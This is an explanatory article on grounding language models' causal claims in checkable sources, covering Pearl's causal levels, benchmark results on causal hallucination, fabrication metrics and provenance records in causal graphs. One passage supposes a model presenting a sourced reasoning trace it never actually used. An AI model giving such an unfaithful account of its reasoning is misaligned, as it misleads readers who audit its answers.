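# Grounding language models' causal claims in real-world evidence

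## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Grounding a language model's causal claims means basing each one on outside evidence that a reader can find and examine, such as a news article or a table of recorded prices. A causal claim states that one thing brings about, prevents or changes another, such as "travel restrictions cut the airline's revenue". Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, constantly make such claims, and some of them are invented. Research on the problem joins two older subjects, the mathematics of cause and effect and the automatic extraction of facts from text. In October 2024, Gendron and colleagues proposed a way to combine the two in *Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models*. They suggested tracing every causal relation that a model extracts to a source, and testing the model's "what if"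 answers against recorded real-world values.

In one example from their paper, the recorded value of Malaysia's stock index was 1,280.63, and language models gave 1,580 and 1,500 as estimates of what it would have been under different circumstances. Both estimates sound reasonable, but we can't check historical records to see which is closer, because the index took only one value at that moment. Statisticians use the term "fundamental problem of causal inference" for the fact that nobody ever observes more than one version of events.

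Grounding would break the answer into pieces that somebody can look up, though it wouldn't fill in the missing number. One piece might be the claim that a certain event pushed the index down, together with the article and passage it came from (the claim's provenance). Another might be the level of the index on a date when that event was absent. A reader who distrusts 1,580 could then point to the piece that looks wrong, which the figure alone doesn't allow.

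### Graphs, models and three kinds of question

A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from causes to effects. For example, a graph might have three variables: whether a disease outbreak is severe (S), whether a government restricts travel (R), and an airline's weekly revenue in millions of dollars (V). Severe outbreaks lead governments to restrict travel (S → R), and restrictions reduce revenue (R → V). Outbreaks also reduce revenue directly, because frightened people stay at home (S → V).

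The graph has no quantities in it. A structural causal model adds them, with a rule for each variable that gives its value from its direct causes and from unobserved factors. With made-up numbers, the rules could be:

- S is 1 (severe) in half of all weeks and 0 (mild) in the rest.
- R equals S in four weeks out of five. In the fifth, politics or delay produces the opposite.
- V = 100 − 40R − 20S + U, where U collects everything else that affects revenue in a particular week. It averages zero and has nothing to do with S or R.

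Much of this vocabulary comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels, and the airline example has a different answer at each.

The lowest level is association, which concerns what seeing one thing implies about another. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. For the airline, the question is what revenue to expect in a week when an observer sees no restrictions. Four in five such weeks are mild, with average revenue of 100, and one in five is severe, with average revenue of 80, so the expected revenue is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 80 = 96.

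Next comes intervention, which means setting a variable to a value from outside. The notation is do(R = 0), and it cuts the arrows into R, so that restrictions no longer depend on the outbreak. If a government never restricted travel at all, half of the weeks would still be severe, and average revenue would be 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 = 90. The 96 was too rosy because weeks without restrictions are mostly weeks without much of an outbreak. The general formula for a graph of this shape is

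P(V | do(R)) = Σₛ P(V | R, S = s) P(S = s)

which takes the outcomes within mild weeks and within severe weeks, then weights them by how common each sort of week is overall. Pearl's own example is a shop that wonders what will happen if it doubles a price. Its sales records can't answer that alone, since whatever led to past price rises may also have affected sales.

The top level concerns counterfactuals, or what would have happened in an observed case if something in it had been different. An example is "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" Even a perfect experiment doesn't answer this question, because nobody can go back to patients who took a drug and watch the same patients not take it.

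Pearl's rule is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. To get from 96 to 90, an analyst has to know that the outbreak affects both restrictions and revenue, and can't confirm this from the revenue figures. Pearl points out that a graph in which every pair of variables is joined, as here, has no testable implications, so the answer depends entirely on the assumptions in the graph. The arrows have to come from somewhere other than the data, and documents are one possible source.

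### A counterfactual in three steps

Suppose that in one week the outbreak was severe, the government restricted travel, and the airline took in 47. How much would it have taken in that week without the restrictions?

1. Infer the unobserved factors. For a severe week with restrictions the rule predicts 100 − 40 − 20 = 40. The airline actually took in 47, so U was 7. Perhaps it had a cargo contract.
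2. Intervene. Replace the rule for R with R = 0 and leave everything else alone.
3. Predict. V = 100 − 0 − 20 + 7 = 87.

The counterfactual answer is 87, whereas the intervention gave 90, because the counterfactual concerns one severe week and assumes the same good luck in the imagined version of that week. *What is a counterfactual*, an introductory post on the forum LessWrong, explains this with a game of chance, in which a player needs to know whether the die would have landed the same way to know how a changed game would have gone.

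If the analyst had left out the arrow from outbreak to revenue, the rule fitted to the data would be V = 96 − 52R + U, because average revenue is 96 in weeks without restrictions and 44 in weeks with them. The same three steps would then give U = 3 and an answer of 99. The missing arrow makes this answer wrong by 12 million dollars, but the arithmetic is correct, so only someone who asks where the arrows came from has a chance of catching the error.

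### Extraction, discovery and inference

Researchers use language models for three different jobs in this area, and the literature often runs them together.

Causal extraction finds the causal relations stated in a text. In one example from the 2024 paper, a model reads a text and draws an arrow from travel restrictions to airline revenue. The extraction is correct if the text makes that claim, even if the claim is false.

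Causal discovery starts from data, such as several years of weekly figures, and tries to infer the arrows from patterns of dependence between the variables. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Causal Modeling* (2024) contrasts discovery with extraction and notes that discovery aims to find the true model, or at least an equivalent graph that implies the same pattern. An equivalent graph can differ greatly from the true one. There are six ways to point the arrows between the airline's three variables without making a loop, and all six imply the same pattern.

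Causal inference takes the graph as known and computes an effect from it. The step from 96 to 90 was inference.

Papers use these labels inconsistently. The 2024 paper called its method "causal structure discovery", although it extracts relations from text. *Causal Cartographer* (Gendron, Rožanec and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds a causal graph from news articles, but calls this task extraction. Some studies also use "discovery" for a fourth practice, in which a researcher gives a model two variable names, with no text or data, and asks whether one causes the other. The model can draw only on its training, and its answer comes with no provenance.

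Moving from a text to a graph can also turn a particular causal claim into a general one. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) separates general causal relations (smoking raises the risk of lung cancer) from claims about a particular situation (this patient's cancer came from smoking). News articles mostly make particular claims. An article may state that restrictions cut one airline's revenue in one month, but an arrow in a reusable graph represents something broader. A model that draws the arrow has generalised, possibly without support from the article.

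### The causal parrots objection

Extraction looks like the least ambitious of the three jobs. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known reason for limiting a language model to it. The paper conjectures that when a model answers a causal question correctly, it is repeating a causal fact from its training text.

The first illustration is altitude and temperature. A physicist can measure both at many places and work out that altitude affects temperature. Other people and language models can then read the result in Wikipedia. The second illustration is a correlation of 0.791 between countries' chocolate consumption and their Nobel laureates per head. National wealth probably explains both. If the training text contains that explanation, a model can correctly answer that more chocolate would not produce more laureates, without having analysed anything. A system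 trained only on text can therefore seem to escape the limits of Pearl's levels, because the text already contains the conclusions of other people's experiments. The text also contains many false causal statements, which would explain why models are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

Proving the conjecture would require finding the relevant facts in the training data and showing that reciting them was the best strategy under the training objective. Zečević and colleagues considered both nearly infeasible, so they tested the models' answers instead. On 20 questions of the type "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", GPT-3 got 45% right and two other models of its era got 50% and 20%. GPT-4 got all 20 right, but an earlier version of the paper was public by then, so the questions may have been in GPT-4's training data.

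Later models do far better on harder tests. The 2023 benchmark CLadder contains yes/no questions at all three of Pearl's levels, and each question includes the graph and the probabilities. GPT-4 scored about 62% on it. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), models that reason step by step before answering scored 89% to 92% on a sample of 100 questions.

Researchers disagree about what those scores mean. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier with no grasp of language, on superficial features of CLadder questions, and it got 87% right. They also deleted the background conditions and the description of the causal graph, without which a question has no valid derivation, and the accuracy of five leading models fell by between 0.6 and 4.2 percentage points. On CounterBench, a separate benchmark of counterfactual questions,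 leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is about chance. The deletion test seems the most damaging of these results. The CounterBench result is harder to interpret because the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1% there. CounterBench must therefore have exploitable surface patterns too, and it's odd that the language models didn't benefit from them.

Two other studies suggest that models rely on recall, though the evidence is weaker for current systems. Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, replaced words such as "smoking" and "cancer" in CLadder questions with placeholders like X₁ and X₂, leaving the graph and the numbers unchanged. On intervention questions, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, and that of nine larger ones fell by 6.7 points. The small models lost no accuracy on purely observational questions. But Yu and Zhou scored immediate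 answers, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason before answering. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on causal questions dropped steadily as the source texts got newer, as one would expect if models remember the older material. The models it tested included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, both now several generations old.

So the claim that language models cannot reason causally is weaker than it was in 2023, at least for the newest ones, but the case for extraction doesn't depend on it. However well a model reasons, it can't infer the arrows of the airline graph from the revenue figures, because the figures don't determine them. If it supplies the arrows from memory, nobody can tell whether they came from a controlled study or a blog post. In *Causal Cartographer*, Gendron and colleagues cite the weak record of language models at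 discovering causal relations beyond what they already know, so they rely on human sources for the relations and use the model only to extract them. Their approach accepts the parrots objection but has the model repeat claims from sources that a reader can check.

### What the 2024 paper showed and what it expected

In the 2024 paper, a language model first reads a document and extracts variables, their values and the causal links between the variables, which form a graph. A second model can merge graphs from several documents, since one article may mention causes that another omits. The method then performs counterfactual inference on the resulting graph, one variable at a time.

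Gendron and colleagues showed that this works from end to end on ordinary news text and produces visible intermediate steps. They traced the models' failures on counterfactual questions mainly to the prediction step, but they did not show that the counterfactual answers were right. They acknowledge in their limitations section that language models supplied the "ground truth" for the comparison, so a good score meant agreement with another model. Such agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct, as the two numbers for the Malaysian index illustrate.

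The rest of the conclusion concerns what the authors expected. If each relation led back to a piece of evidence, and if real-world values replaced the model-made reference answers, they thought the method would avoid hallucination. They also held that reasoning in separate steps would let people audit the answers, that is, check them step by step against something other than the model's own assurance. All of this is plausible, and it packs several different assumptions together. Written out as an argument, the proposal needs five premises:

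1. The model extracts only what the source says. If an article mentions restrictions in one sentence and falling revenue in the next, without connecting them, then an arrow between the two is a fabricated causal claim, even if it happens to be true.
2. The source is right. A newspaper can state perfectly clearly that chocolate produces Nobel laureates.
3. The model builds its answer from the sourced relations, and doing so cuts fabrication. A model with a well-sourced graph in front of it can still ignore the graph and answer from memory.
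4. Recorded values can stand in for counterfactual outcomes. Nobody ever recorded the airline's 87, but there may be a record of some other severe week without restrictions. Revenue in such weeks averages 80, because the other week doesn't share the first one's cargo contract.
5. A person can check the trace, and the trace shows how the answer arose.

These premises can fail separately. Even if extraction is perfect, an article that overlooks the outbreak's direct effect leads to 99 instead of 87, with a real citation attached. Premise 4 is about testing, so a system could produce well-sourced answers even if no recorded value were close enough to score them against.

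The fifth premise combines two claims, that a reader can check the steps in a trace and that the model used those steps to reach its answer. The second is much harder to establish, because a reader may be able to confirm every link and sum without learning whether the model used any of them. For example, a model could present an event, a sourced causal link and a calculation ending at 1,580 when it had only recalled that the index once stood near that level.

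## What counts as a fabricated causal claim, and how it is measured

A fabricated causal claim is a causal claim that is absent from the evidence that the model received or cites. Suppose the evidence is this invented passage:

> The government closed the border in March because hospitals were filling up. The closure cut the airline's revenue on routes without a cargo contract. The airline's share price and the city's hotel bookings fell together that spring. In June the airline appointed a new chief executive.

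A model could go wrong with it in at least five ways.

| Error | The model's claim | What the passage contains |
|---|---|---|
| Invented link | The loss of revenue led the airline to replace its chief executive. | Both events, with no connection between them |
| Reversed arrow | Hospitals filled up because the government closed the border. | The same link in the other direction |
| Correlation restated as a cause | Falling hotel bookings pulled down the airline's share price. | Two things that fell together |
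| Link pinned on a source that lacks it | According to this article, fear of infection kept passengers at home. | Nothing about fear, which the model read about elsewhere |
| Dropped condition | The closure cut the airline's revenue. | A cut on some routes only |

An invented link has to come out of the causal graph, whereas a link attributed to the wrong article may only need a new citation. A dropped condition is easy to miss because every word of the model's sentence is also in the passage. But the model's shorter sentence implies that total revenue fell, while the passage leaves open the possibility that the cargo routes made up the loss.

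*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) partly measures how often recent models make some of these errors. It asks multiple-choice questions about short texts, with wrong options that include reversed causes, statements with no basis in the text, and true but irrelevant facts from it. For a text about a car crash caused by brake failure, an irrelevant fact might be that the car was on Main Street. Gemini 3 Pro picked the stated cause 93.5% of the time and GPT-5 93.0%, compared with 95.8% for people. When Gemini 3 Flash chose wrongly, it picked an irrelevant fact in 46% of cases, a baseless statement in 29% and a reversed cause in 14%. On counterfactual questions it made more than three times as many errors, and half of them were baseless statements. So models find a stated cause almost as well as people do, but they make unsupported claims more often when a question goes beyond what the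 text states. Because every question has a correct option, the benchmark doesn't measure how often a model reports a cause when the text gives none.

There is some evidence on that point for correlations. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) tested three models on health scenarios with too little information to establish a cause, and all three systematically inferred one anyway. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a better answer would acknowledge that the evidence doesn't establish a cause, give a specific reason why not, and suggest a way to find out. A cautious model asked about the hotels and the share price would point out that the border closure could have hurt both.

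### Unsupported and untrue

A causal claim can be true and still count as fabricated. Suppose fear of infection did keep passengers at home, but the claim isn't in the article. A model that attributes it to the article has fabricated something, because a reader who checks the citation will find no support for the claim and can't tell it from a false one.

In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021), Cao, Dong and Cheung found that much of what automatic summaries add to their source is true. In an example from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), an article discusses a London mayoral election without giving the year, and the model's summary correctly adds 2016. Researchers disagree about whether to accept such additions. Accepting them seems reasonable for a date in a summary, but much less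 so for an arrow in a causal graph, because the citation is supposed to show where the arrow came from.

Suppose instead that the passage is wrong, and the government closed the border to please voters while the hospitals were half empty. If a model repeats the passage's explanation, its claim is false but not fabricated. The reporter made the mistake, and checking the claim against the passage won't reveal it.

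In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) count a statement s as supported by a source P if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". They deliberately avoid judging whether s is true, and leave source quality to other measures. The test allows some inference. For example, a source that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, even though the source never states his age. It's harder to say how much inference to allow for causal claims, since sources can support them to very different degrees.

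Grounding directly affects only whether the sources support a model's claims. For example, a model might make 100 causal claims about a set of articles. The articles support 70 of them, and 60 of those 70 are true. Of the 30 unsupported claims, 18 are true. A perfect grounding system would delete all 30, raising the share of true claims from 78% to 86%. But if the model's memory had been better and 28 of the 30 had been true, deleting them would have lowered the share from 88% to 86%. In both cases, the unsupported share falls from 30% to zero, and the accuracy of the remaining claims depends on the articles.

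### Event pairs and over-reporting

Most measurements of how readily models report causal links come from a task called event causality identification, in which a researcher marks two events in a text and asks a model whether one caused the other. In one example, a woman returns to the food plant that suspended her and opens fire, killing two colleagues and injuring a third. The marked events are "suspended" and "injuring", and the correct answer is yes. Researchers who use this task use the term "causal hallucination" for a model's tendency to report a causal link whether or not one exists.

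The best-known result, now dated, comes from *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2023), which tested four OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-4. On EventStoryLine, a collection of annotated news stories, GPT-4 identified 94.7% of the causal pairs of events, but it also reported a link in 58.6% of the pairs that had none. Because most pairs have no causal link, only 27.2% of the links it reported were in the annotations. On another dataset, where causal pairs are rarer still, the figure was 6.1%.

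Gao and colleagues suspected that models produce false causal claims partly because their training text contains many statements that one thing led to another but few that two things are unrelated. They suspected that training on human feedback also contributes. When they applied it to a small open model, the model's accuracy on non-causal pairs fell from 18.6% to 1.5%.

The wording of the question also had a large effect. With the standard question, text-davinci-003, one of the older models, got 67.7% of the non-causal pairs and 74.4% of the causal pairs right. Those figures changed to 91.7% and 44.4% when the prompt asked for "one-step" causes, and to 0.8% and 98.5% with a prompt built around what would otherwise have happened. Because accuracy on the two kinds of pairs moved in opposite directions, this looks more like a shifting threshold for answering yes than a change in the ability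 to recognise causes.

Some of the "errors" are also debatable. In one story, a man walks into his former office with a shotgun, shoots three people and flees. The annotators marked no causal relationship between "walked" and "fleeing", but the model answered that there is one. The model's answer is arguably right, since the man could hardly have fled the office without first walking into it.

Whether an extracted causal claim counts as an error depends largely on the annotation rules. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts*, Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues (2026) told annotators to mark reported claims, such as "Scientists believe X causes Y", as non-causal, along with anything doubtful. Under those rules, a model makes an error if it extracts a causal claim from a quoted expert, even though a grounding system would need that claim,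 attributed to the expert by name.

### Causal neglect

Later work found that some models under-report causal links instead. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Causal Bias in LLMs via Potential Outcomes Framework*, built a test from EventStoryLine with equal numbers of causal and non-causal pairs. They varied the length of the text, the number of events and the distance between the two events, one at a time. In every subset, GPT-3.5 over-reported links and Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, under-reported them, which the paper calls causal neglect. On texts of under 300 words, Qwen's accuracy was 49.3 points lower on causal pairs than on non-causal ones. It often replied that the context was limited and the link needed further confirmation.

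The evidence in the survey of contextual causality by Zhao and colleagues is narrower than its claim that Qwen models in general neglect causal links. Qwen2.5-7B neglected links in the shortest texts but over-reported them in longer ones. A version of Qwen2.5-14B with further training on the output of another model, DeepSeek-R1, over-reported links in every subset. Prompts also affect the results. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to reason step by step, its 4.2-point lean towards causal answers on short texts became a 46.5-point lean towards non-causal answers.

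Zhao and colleagues attribute neglect to a lack of causal knowledge, because people could use their own knowledge to judge the same pairs correctly. This is a slightly odd criticism when the goal is grounding. If a reader needs background knowledge to see a link, the text may not contain it, and a grounding system should leave out links that the text doesn't contain. Neglect is harmful when the text does contain the link. In the earlier airline example, omitting one link changed the counterfactual answer from 87 to 99.

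### The Causal Hallucination Rate

In April 2026, Zhao and Yan (2026), in *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, proposed a single number for the lean towards causal answers:

CHR = accuracy on causal pairs − accuracy on non-causal pairs

A model that gets 95% of causal pairs and 20% of non-causal pairs right has a Causal Hallucination Rate of 75 points. A positive score means the model over-reports causal links, and a negative score means it under-reports them.

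Despite its name, this isn't the rate at which a model makes things up. Let h be the share of causal pairs for which the model answers yes, and f the share of non-causal pairs for which it answers yes. Accuracy is then h on causal pairs and 1 − f on non-causal pairs, so

CHR = h + f − 1

mean accuracy = (1 + h − f) / 2

The CHR depends only on the sum of h and f, which reflects how often the model answers "yes" when both kinds of pair count equally. The difference between h and f measures how well the model tells the two kinds apart, and it affects only the mean accuracy. In the example, h is 95% and f is 80%, so a coin that came up "yes" 87.5% of the time would also score 75, while a fair coin would score zero, the same as a perfect model.

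Zhao and Yan used the measure to guide the training of small models. They had Llama 3.1-8B write step-by-step explanations of event pairs, kept the ones that reached the right answer, had the small model rewrite them, and trained it on the rewritten versions. The CHR of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 83.54 to 6.26, but its mean accuracy rose only from 52.97% to 66.00%. The table shows these results next to the scores of larger models on EventStoryLine. The two middle columns can be calculated from the CHR and the mean accuracy.

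| Model | Causal pairs right | Non-causal pairs right | CHR | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 50.00% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94.7% | 11.2% | 83.54 | 52.97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 69.1% | 62.9% | 6.26 | 66.00% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 79.1% | 35.6% | 43.43 | 57.36% |
| GPT-4 | 94.7% | 41.4% | 53.30 | 68.05% (corrected) |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 89.3% | 28.7% | 60.59 | 58.97% |
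| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.9% | 28.6% | 60.27 | 58.76% |

The mean accuracy in the GPT-4 row should be 68.05%, not the 51.40% that Zhao and Yan give. The row's CHR of 53.30 is exactly the gap between the two accuracies that Gao and colleagues reported in 2023, and those two accuracies average 68.05%. The 51.40% matches the overall accuracy they reported on a test set made up mostly of non-causal pairs. With the corrected figure, GPT-4 has a slightly higher mean accuracy than the fine-tuned small model, although its CHR is more than eight times as high. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how the strongest current models would perform.

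The fine-tuning helped. Before it, the small model answered yes to 95% of causal pairs and 89% of non-causal ones, so it could barely tell them apart. Afterwards the figures were 69% and 37%. But the test data contain almost five non-causal pairs for every causal one, so only about 29% of the links that the fine-tuned model reports would match the annotations, up from 19%. For somebody building a causal graph, that figure matters much more than the drop in the CHR.

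A further experiment by Zhao and Yan shows the blind spot. When they gave the fine-tuned model a false hint about every pair, its mean accuracy fell from 66.00% to 63.08%, but its CHR also fell, from 6.26 to 2.26, which counts as an improvement.

### From event pairs to long answers

In a pair test, the researcher picks the events and the model only confirms or denies a link, whereas a model writing a long answer also selects the events. Gao and colleagues came closer to the long-answer case by asking GPT-3.5-turbo to list the causal pairs in a sentence. With the yes/no question, it had found 80.2% of the annotated pairs, and 27.6% of the links it reported were correct. With three versions of the open request, it found at most 16.3% of the pairs, and at most 14.1% of its links were correct. The scoring was lenient, since sharing one word with the annotated cause and one with the annotated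 effect was enough for a match. Part of the drop probably occurred because the model picked out different events from the annotators, which isn't fabrication.

Multiple-choice questions can overstate how well a model identifies causes. GPT-4 got 98.1% right on a multiple-choice test of everyday causes. When Gao and colleagues turned each option into a separate yes/no question, GPT-4 rejected only 38.5% of the wrong options.

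Yes/no questions also miss most of the errors in the border example. If the question is only whether the closure and the full hospitals are causally related, the right answer is yes whichever one caused the other. *Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation* (2025) avoids this problem by scoring direction separately. But the answers still contain no citations or conditions, so the test can't detect a wrong citation or a dropped condition. A model may also fabricate in its reasoning rather than in its verdict. Gao and colleagues examined 100 of GPT-4's errors and found that in 45 of them the model had made up conditions to justify its answer. A pair test records each of these as one wrong answer, however much the model invented.

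Measuring fabrication in a long answer starts with splitting the answer into claims. The survey by Zhao and colleagues suggests following the example of FActScore and FacTool, which break a text into small units and verify each one. Causal sentences are hard to split. "The closure grounded flights, which cut revenue on routes without a cargo contract" contains two causal links and a condition on the second. If the splitting step produces "grounded flights cut revenue", it has dropped the condition, and the error is counted against the model. A sentence such as "This made things worse" can't be checked until someone works out what "this" and "things" refer to.

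Measurement also requires a judge to compare each claim with its source. A workable rule is to accept a claim s from a source P if "According to P, s" is true. Rashkin and colleagues found moderate to high agreement among trained annotators who applied this rule to summaries, conversations and descriptions of tables. They didn't test it on causal claims in particular, and annotators seem likely to disagree over cases like the gunman's flight. A language model is a cheaper judge, but one that infers causal links too readily would approve the claims it should catch.

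Finally, a fabrication rate depends on its denominator. Suppose one answer makes four causal claims, one of them fabricated, and another makes twenty, three of them fabricated. The first answer is worse per claim (25% against 15%), the second is worse per answer (three fabrications against one), and they tie if the measure is the share of answers with any fabrication. The rate per claim seems the fairest way to compare systems whose answers differ in length, but a model can lower it by padding its answers with safe claims copied from the source, or by making one safe claim and stopping. Padding would not lower the raw number of fabricated claims, and the share of the source's causal links that an answer includes would show when it makes too few claims.

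## Extracting causal relations and recording their sources

Grounding can only work if a model extracts only what is in its source. Causal Cartographer, which Gendron and colleagues published in May 2025 as a follow-up to their earlier proposal, shows how hard this is. One of its agents builds a causal graph from news articles and another uses the graph to answer questions, so the answers can't be better sourced than the graph.

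### From a news sentence to a stored record

Suppose the extraction agent receives this invented sentence:

> New travel restrictions cut demand for jet fuel on Monday, and crude oil fell 6%.

It works through five steps.

1. Define the variables. The sentence contains three: travel restrictions (in force), demand for jet fuel (lower) and the price of crude oil (down 6%). The agent stores each one with snippets of text that support it.
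2. Propose unobserved common causes. The agent considers what might drive two of the variables at once. The severity of the pandemic is an obvious candidate, since it could bring in restrictions and also make people buy less oil.
3. Match the variables to existing nodes. An earlier article may already have produced a node for the price of crude. The agent searches by embedding, which means that it converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and looks for the closest nodes. It also moves along the arrows of the graph to inspect their neighbours. If it finds a match it reuses the node, and otherwise it creates a new one.
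4. Add the relations. The agent draws an arrow from restrictions to jet fuel demand, and probably another from jet fuel demand to the price of crude.
5. Save the document as a world, meaning this article's own set of values for the variables. Monday's 6% fall then stays separate from the price changes in other articles, and the system can later compare one world with another to estimate a counterfactual.

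The arrow from jet fuel demand to the price of crude is doubtful. The sentence attributes the drop in jet fuel demand to restrictions, but it connects the fall in crude to that drop only with "and". Most readers would infer that one caused the other, and they may well be right. But oil could have fallen that day because of a dispute between producers, so a strict extractor would leave the arrow out.

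The search for common causes departs further from the text, because the model has to supply causes that the article may not mention. There is good reason to search for them, since news articles often omit causes and one missing arrow was enough to spoil the counterfactual in the airline example. But if the article doesn't mention the pandemic, the arrows from it come from the model's memory, and presenting them as the article's claims would be fabrication. The step therefore makes the graph less faithful to the article but may produce a better causal model, which seems reasonable if the graph clearly labels the additions as the model's own.

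Gendron and colleagues ran the agent on 500 news events from 2020 that concerned oil prices. The resulting graph, CausalWorld, has 975 variables and 1,337 relations, which is fewer than three relations per event. About 360 of the variables (37%) appear in two or more documents and link the parts of the graph that come from different documents. Each of the other 610 or so depends on a single document. The graph also contains 149 cycles, in which a chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself.

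### What a reader can trace

In CausalWorld's published format, variables have a field for supporting snippets. Relations have a description and some context, but no such field. This omission is odd because the relations contain the causal claims, which readers are more likely to doubt than the existence of a variable such as the price of crude oil.

For the invented sentence, the gap does little harm. A reader who doubts the link between jet fuel and crude can look up both variables, see that both have the same sentence as a snippet, and notice that it joins them only with "and". The check gets much harder as the nodes collect snippets. If the crude price has snippets from forty articles and jet fuel demand has snippets from six, the reader has to guess which of them the arrow came from. To show that no article contains the link, the reader would have to go back to the full articles, since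 the agent chose the snippets to support the variables and might have left out the relevant sentence. The description of the relation isn't evidence for the link, because a model wrote it.

A record for each relation would make these checks quick. It would need roughly these fields, filled in here for the link between restrictions and jet fuel.

| Field | Entry | Error that a reader could catch |
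|---|---|---|
| Passage | "New travel restrictions cut demand for jet fuel on Monday" | A link that the text doesn't contain |
| Document | Headline, outlet and an archived copy | A link attributed to the wrong article |
| Date | Date of publication, and the Monday in question | A link carried over to another period |
| Direction | Restrictions lower demand | A reversed arrow |
| Conditions | Jet fuel only, where the new restrictions apply | A dropped condition |
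| Asserted by | The reporter | An expert's opinion or a model's suggestion passed off as the article's own claim |

Conditions are probably the hardest field to fill in consistently. In *Causality extraction from medical text using Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Gopalakrishnan, Garbayo and Zadrozny (2024) had two people label the causes, effects, conditions and recommended actions in seven medical guidelines on diabetes in pregnancy. Their agreement was 0.88 for effects but 0.67 for conditions, where 1 is perfect agreement.

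The last field is easy to lose during processing. *Mining Natural Language Internet Data for Causality* (Hagen, Allein and Potthast, 2026) describes a graph of causal claims built from post titles on Reddit's science forum. One post title says that scientists believe psilocybin might have antidepressant effects. The software that organises the graph treated this as implying that psilocybin might have those effects, which drops the scientists from the claim.

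Hagen and colleagues also distinguish between two meanings of an arrow in a causal graph. In their graph, an arrow means "source s claims that A causes B", so two arrows can contradict each other without the graph being wrong. In a structural causal model, an arrow means that A directly causes B. Treating the first kind of arrow as the second requires assuming that the claim is true, that no intermediate step is missing, and that the reporter's unstated conditions hold. Causal Cartographer treats arrows this way when its reasoning agent computes with those taken from the news. Recording who asserts each link would at least show where these assumptions are being made.

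Some systems have no sources to record. *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (2025) describes DEMOCRITUS, which asks a language model for causal statements and joins thousands of them into a graph. This avoids errors in extracting claims from documents, but readers have no passage to check, and the causal parrots objection applies to every arrow in the graph.

### Two older collections

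Hagen and colleagues compare their causal graph with six earlier ones, three of which record where each relation came from. The two largest of the six, with 63 million and 89 million relations, don't.

Of the three, CauseNet is the largest that reports its size. Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues (2020), in *CauseNet*, extracted 11.6 million relations from Wikipedia and a 2012 snapshot of 733 million web pages, before large language models were available for the job. They started with a few known pairs, such as smoking and cancer, and collected sentences that contained both words. They then learned grammatical patterns from those sentences, such as "X leads to Y", and used them to find new pairs. For a relation taken from a sentence, CauseNet stores the sentence, the pattern that matched it and the web address, so a reader can go straight from the relation to its source passage. Heindorf and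 colleagues chose not to record what else has to hold for a cause to take effect, so CauseNet has no field for conditions.

They checked samples by hand and estimated that 83% of the relations were correct extractions. The estimate was 96% for relations that at least two different patterns had found, but these make up only 1.7% of the graph. Both figures measure whether the text makes the claim, and the criteria for a causal claim were generous. Two of the five most productive patterns look for the phrase "associated with", so a sentence that reports a correlation can count as a correct extraction, even though the previous section would class the result as a correlation restated as a cause. The graph also includes the claim that vaccines cause autism, which Heindorf and colleagues mention as an example of what people say on the web.

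They also tested the graph on 2,169 search queries of the form "can A cause B?" When CauseNet contained the relation, the right answer was yes 90% of the time, only slightly higher than the 84% for all the questions. The graph contained only 27% of the relations it should have confirmed.

INDRA, which assembles biological mechanisms from research papers, has richer records. In *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale*, Bachman, Gyori and Sorger (2023) ran six text-reading programs on 567,507 publications and combined the output with existing databases. After filtering and merging duplicates, they had about 900,000 distinct statements, such as "MAP2K1 phosphorylates MAPK1" (one protein attaches a phosphate group to another). Each mention of a statement is stored with its sentence and the paper's identifier. According to *From word models to executable models of signaling networks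 using automated assembly*, an earlier description of the system, a record can also specify conditions on a molecule's state, such as a mutation or a location in the cell.

INDRA also assigns each statement a belief score, an estimate of the chance that the programs extracted it correctly. To calibrate the score, two of the researchers checked a sample by hand. For a program called Reach, they found that 57 of 119 statements with a single mention were correct (48%), compared with 26 of 41 with two mentions (63%) and 20 of 24 with ten (83%). But a program can make the same error in many papers. Another program wrongly extracted the statement that the protein MAOA binds MAOB from ten different papers. The papers reported a statistical association, which the program recorded as a physical one.

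The formula for the belief score therefore has two kinds of error. With k mentions, the chance that a statement is wrong is

P(wrong) = s + (1 − s)rᵏ

where s is the rate of systematic errors, which affect every mention, and r is the rate of random errors, which have to happen k times in a row. Setting s to 0.17 matches Reach's results at ten mentions, and its results at one mention then require r to be about 0.42. With these values, the formula predicts that 68% of statements with two mentions are correct, which is fairly close to the observed 63%. It also predicts that no number of further mentions would get Reach above 83%.

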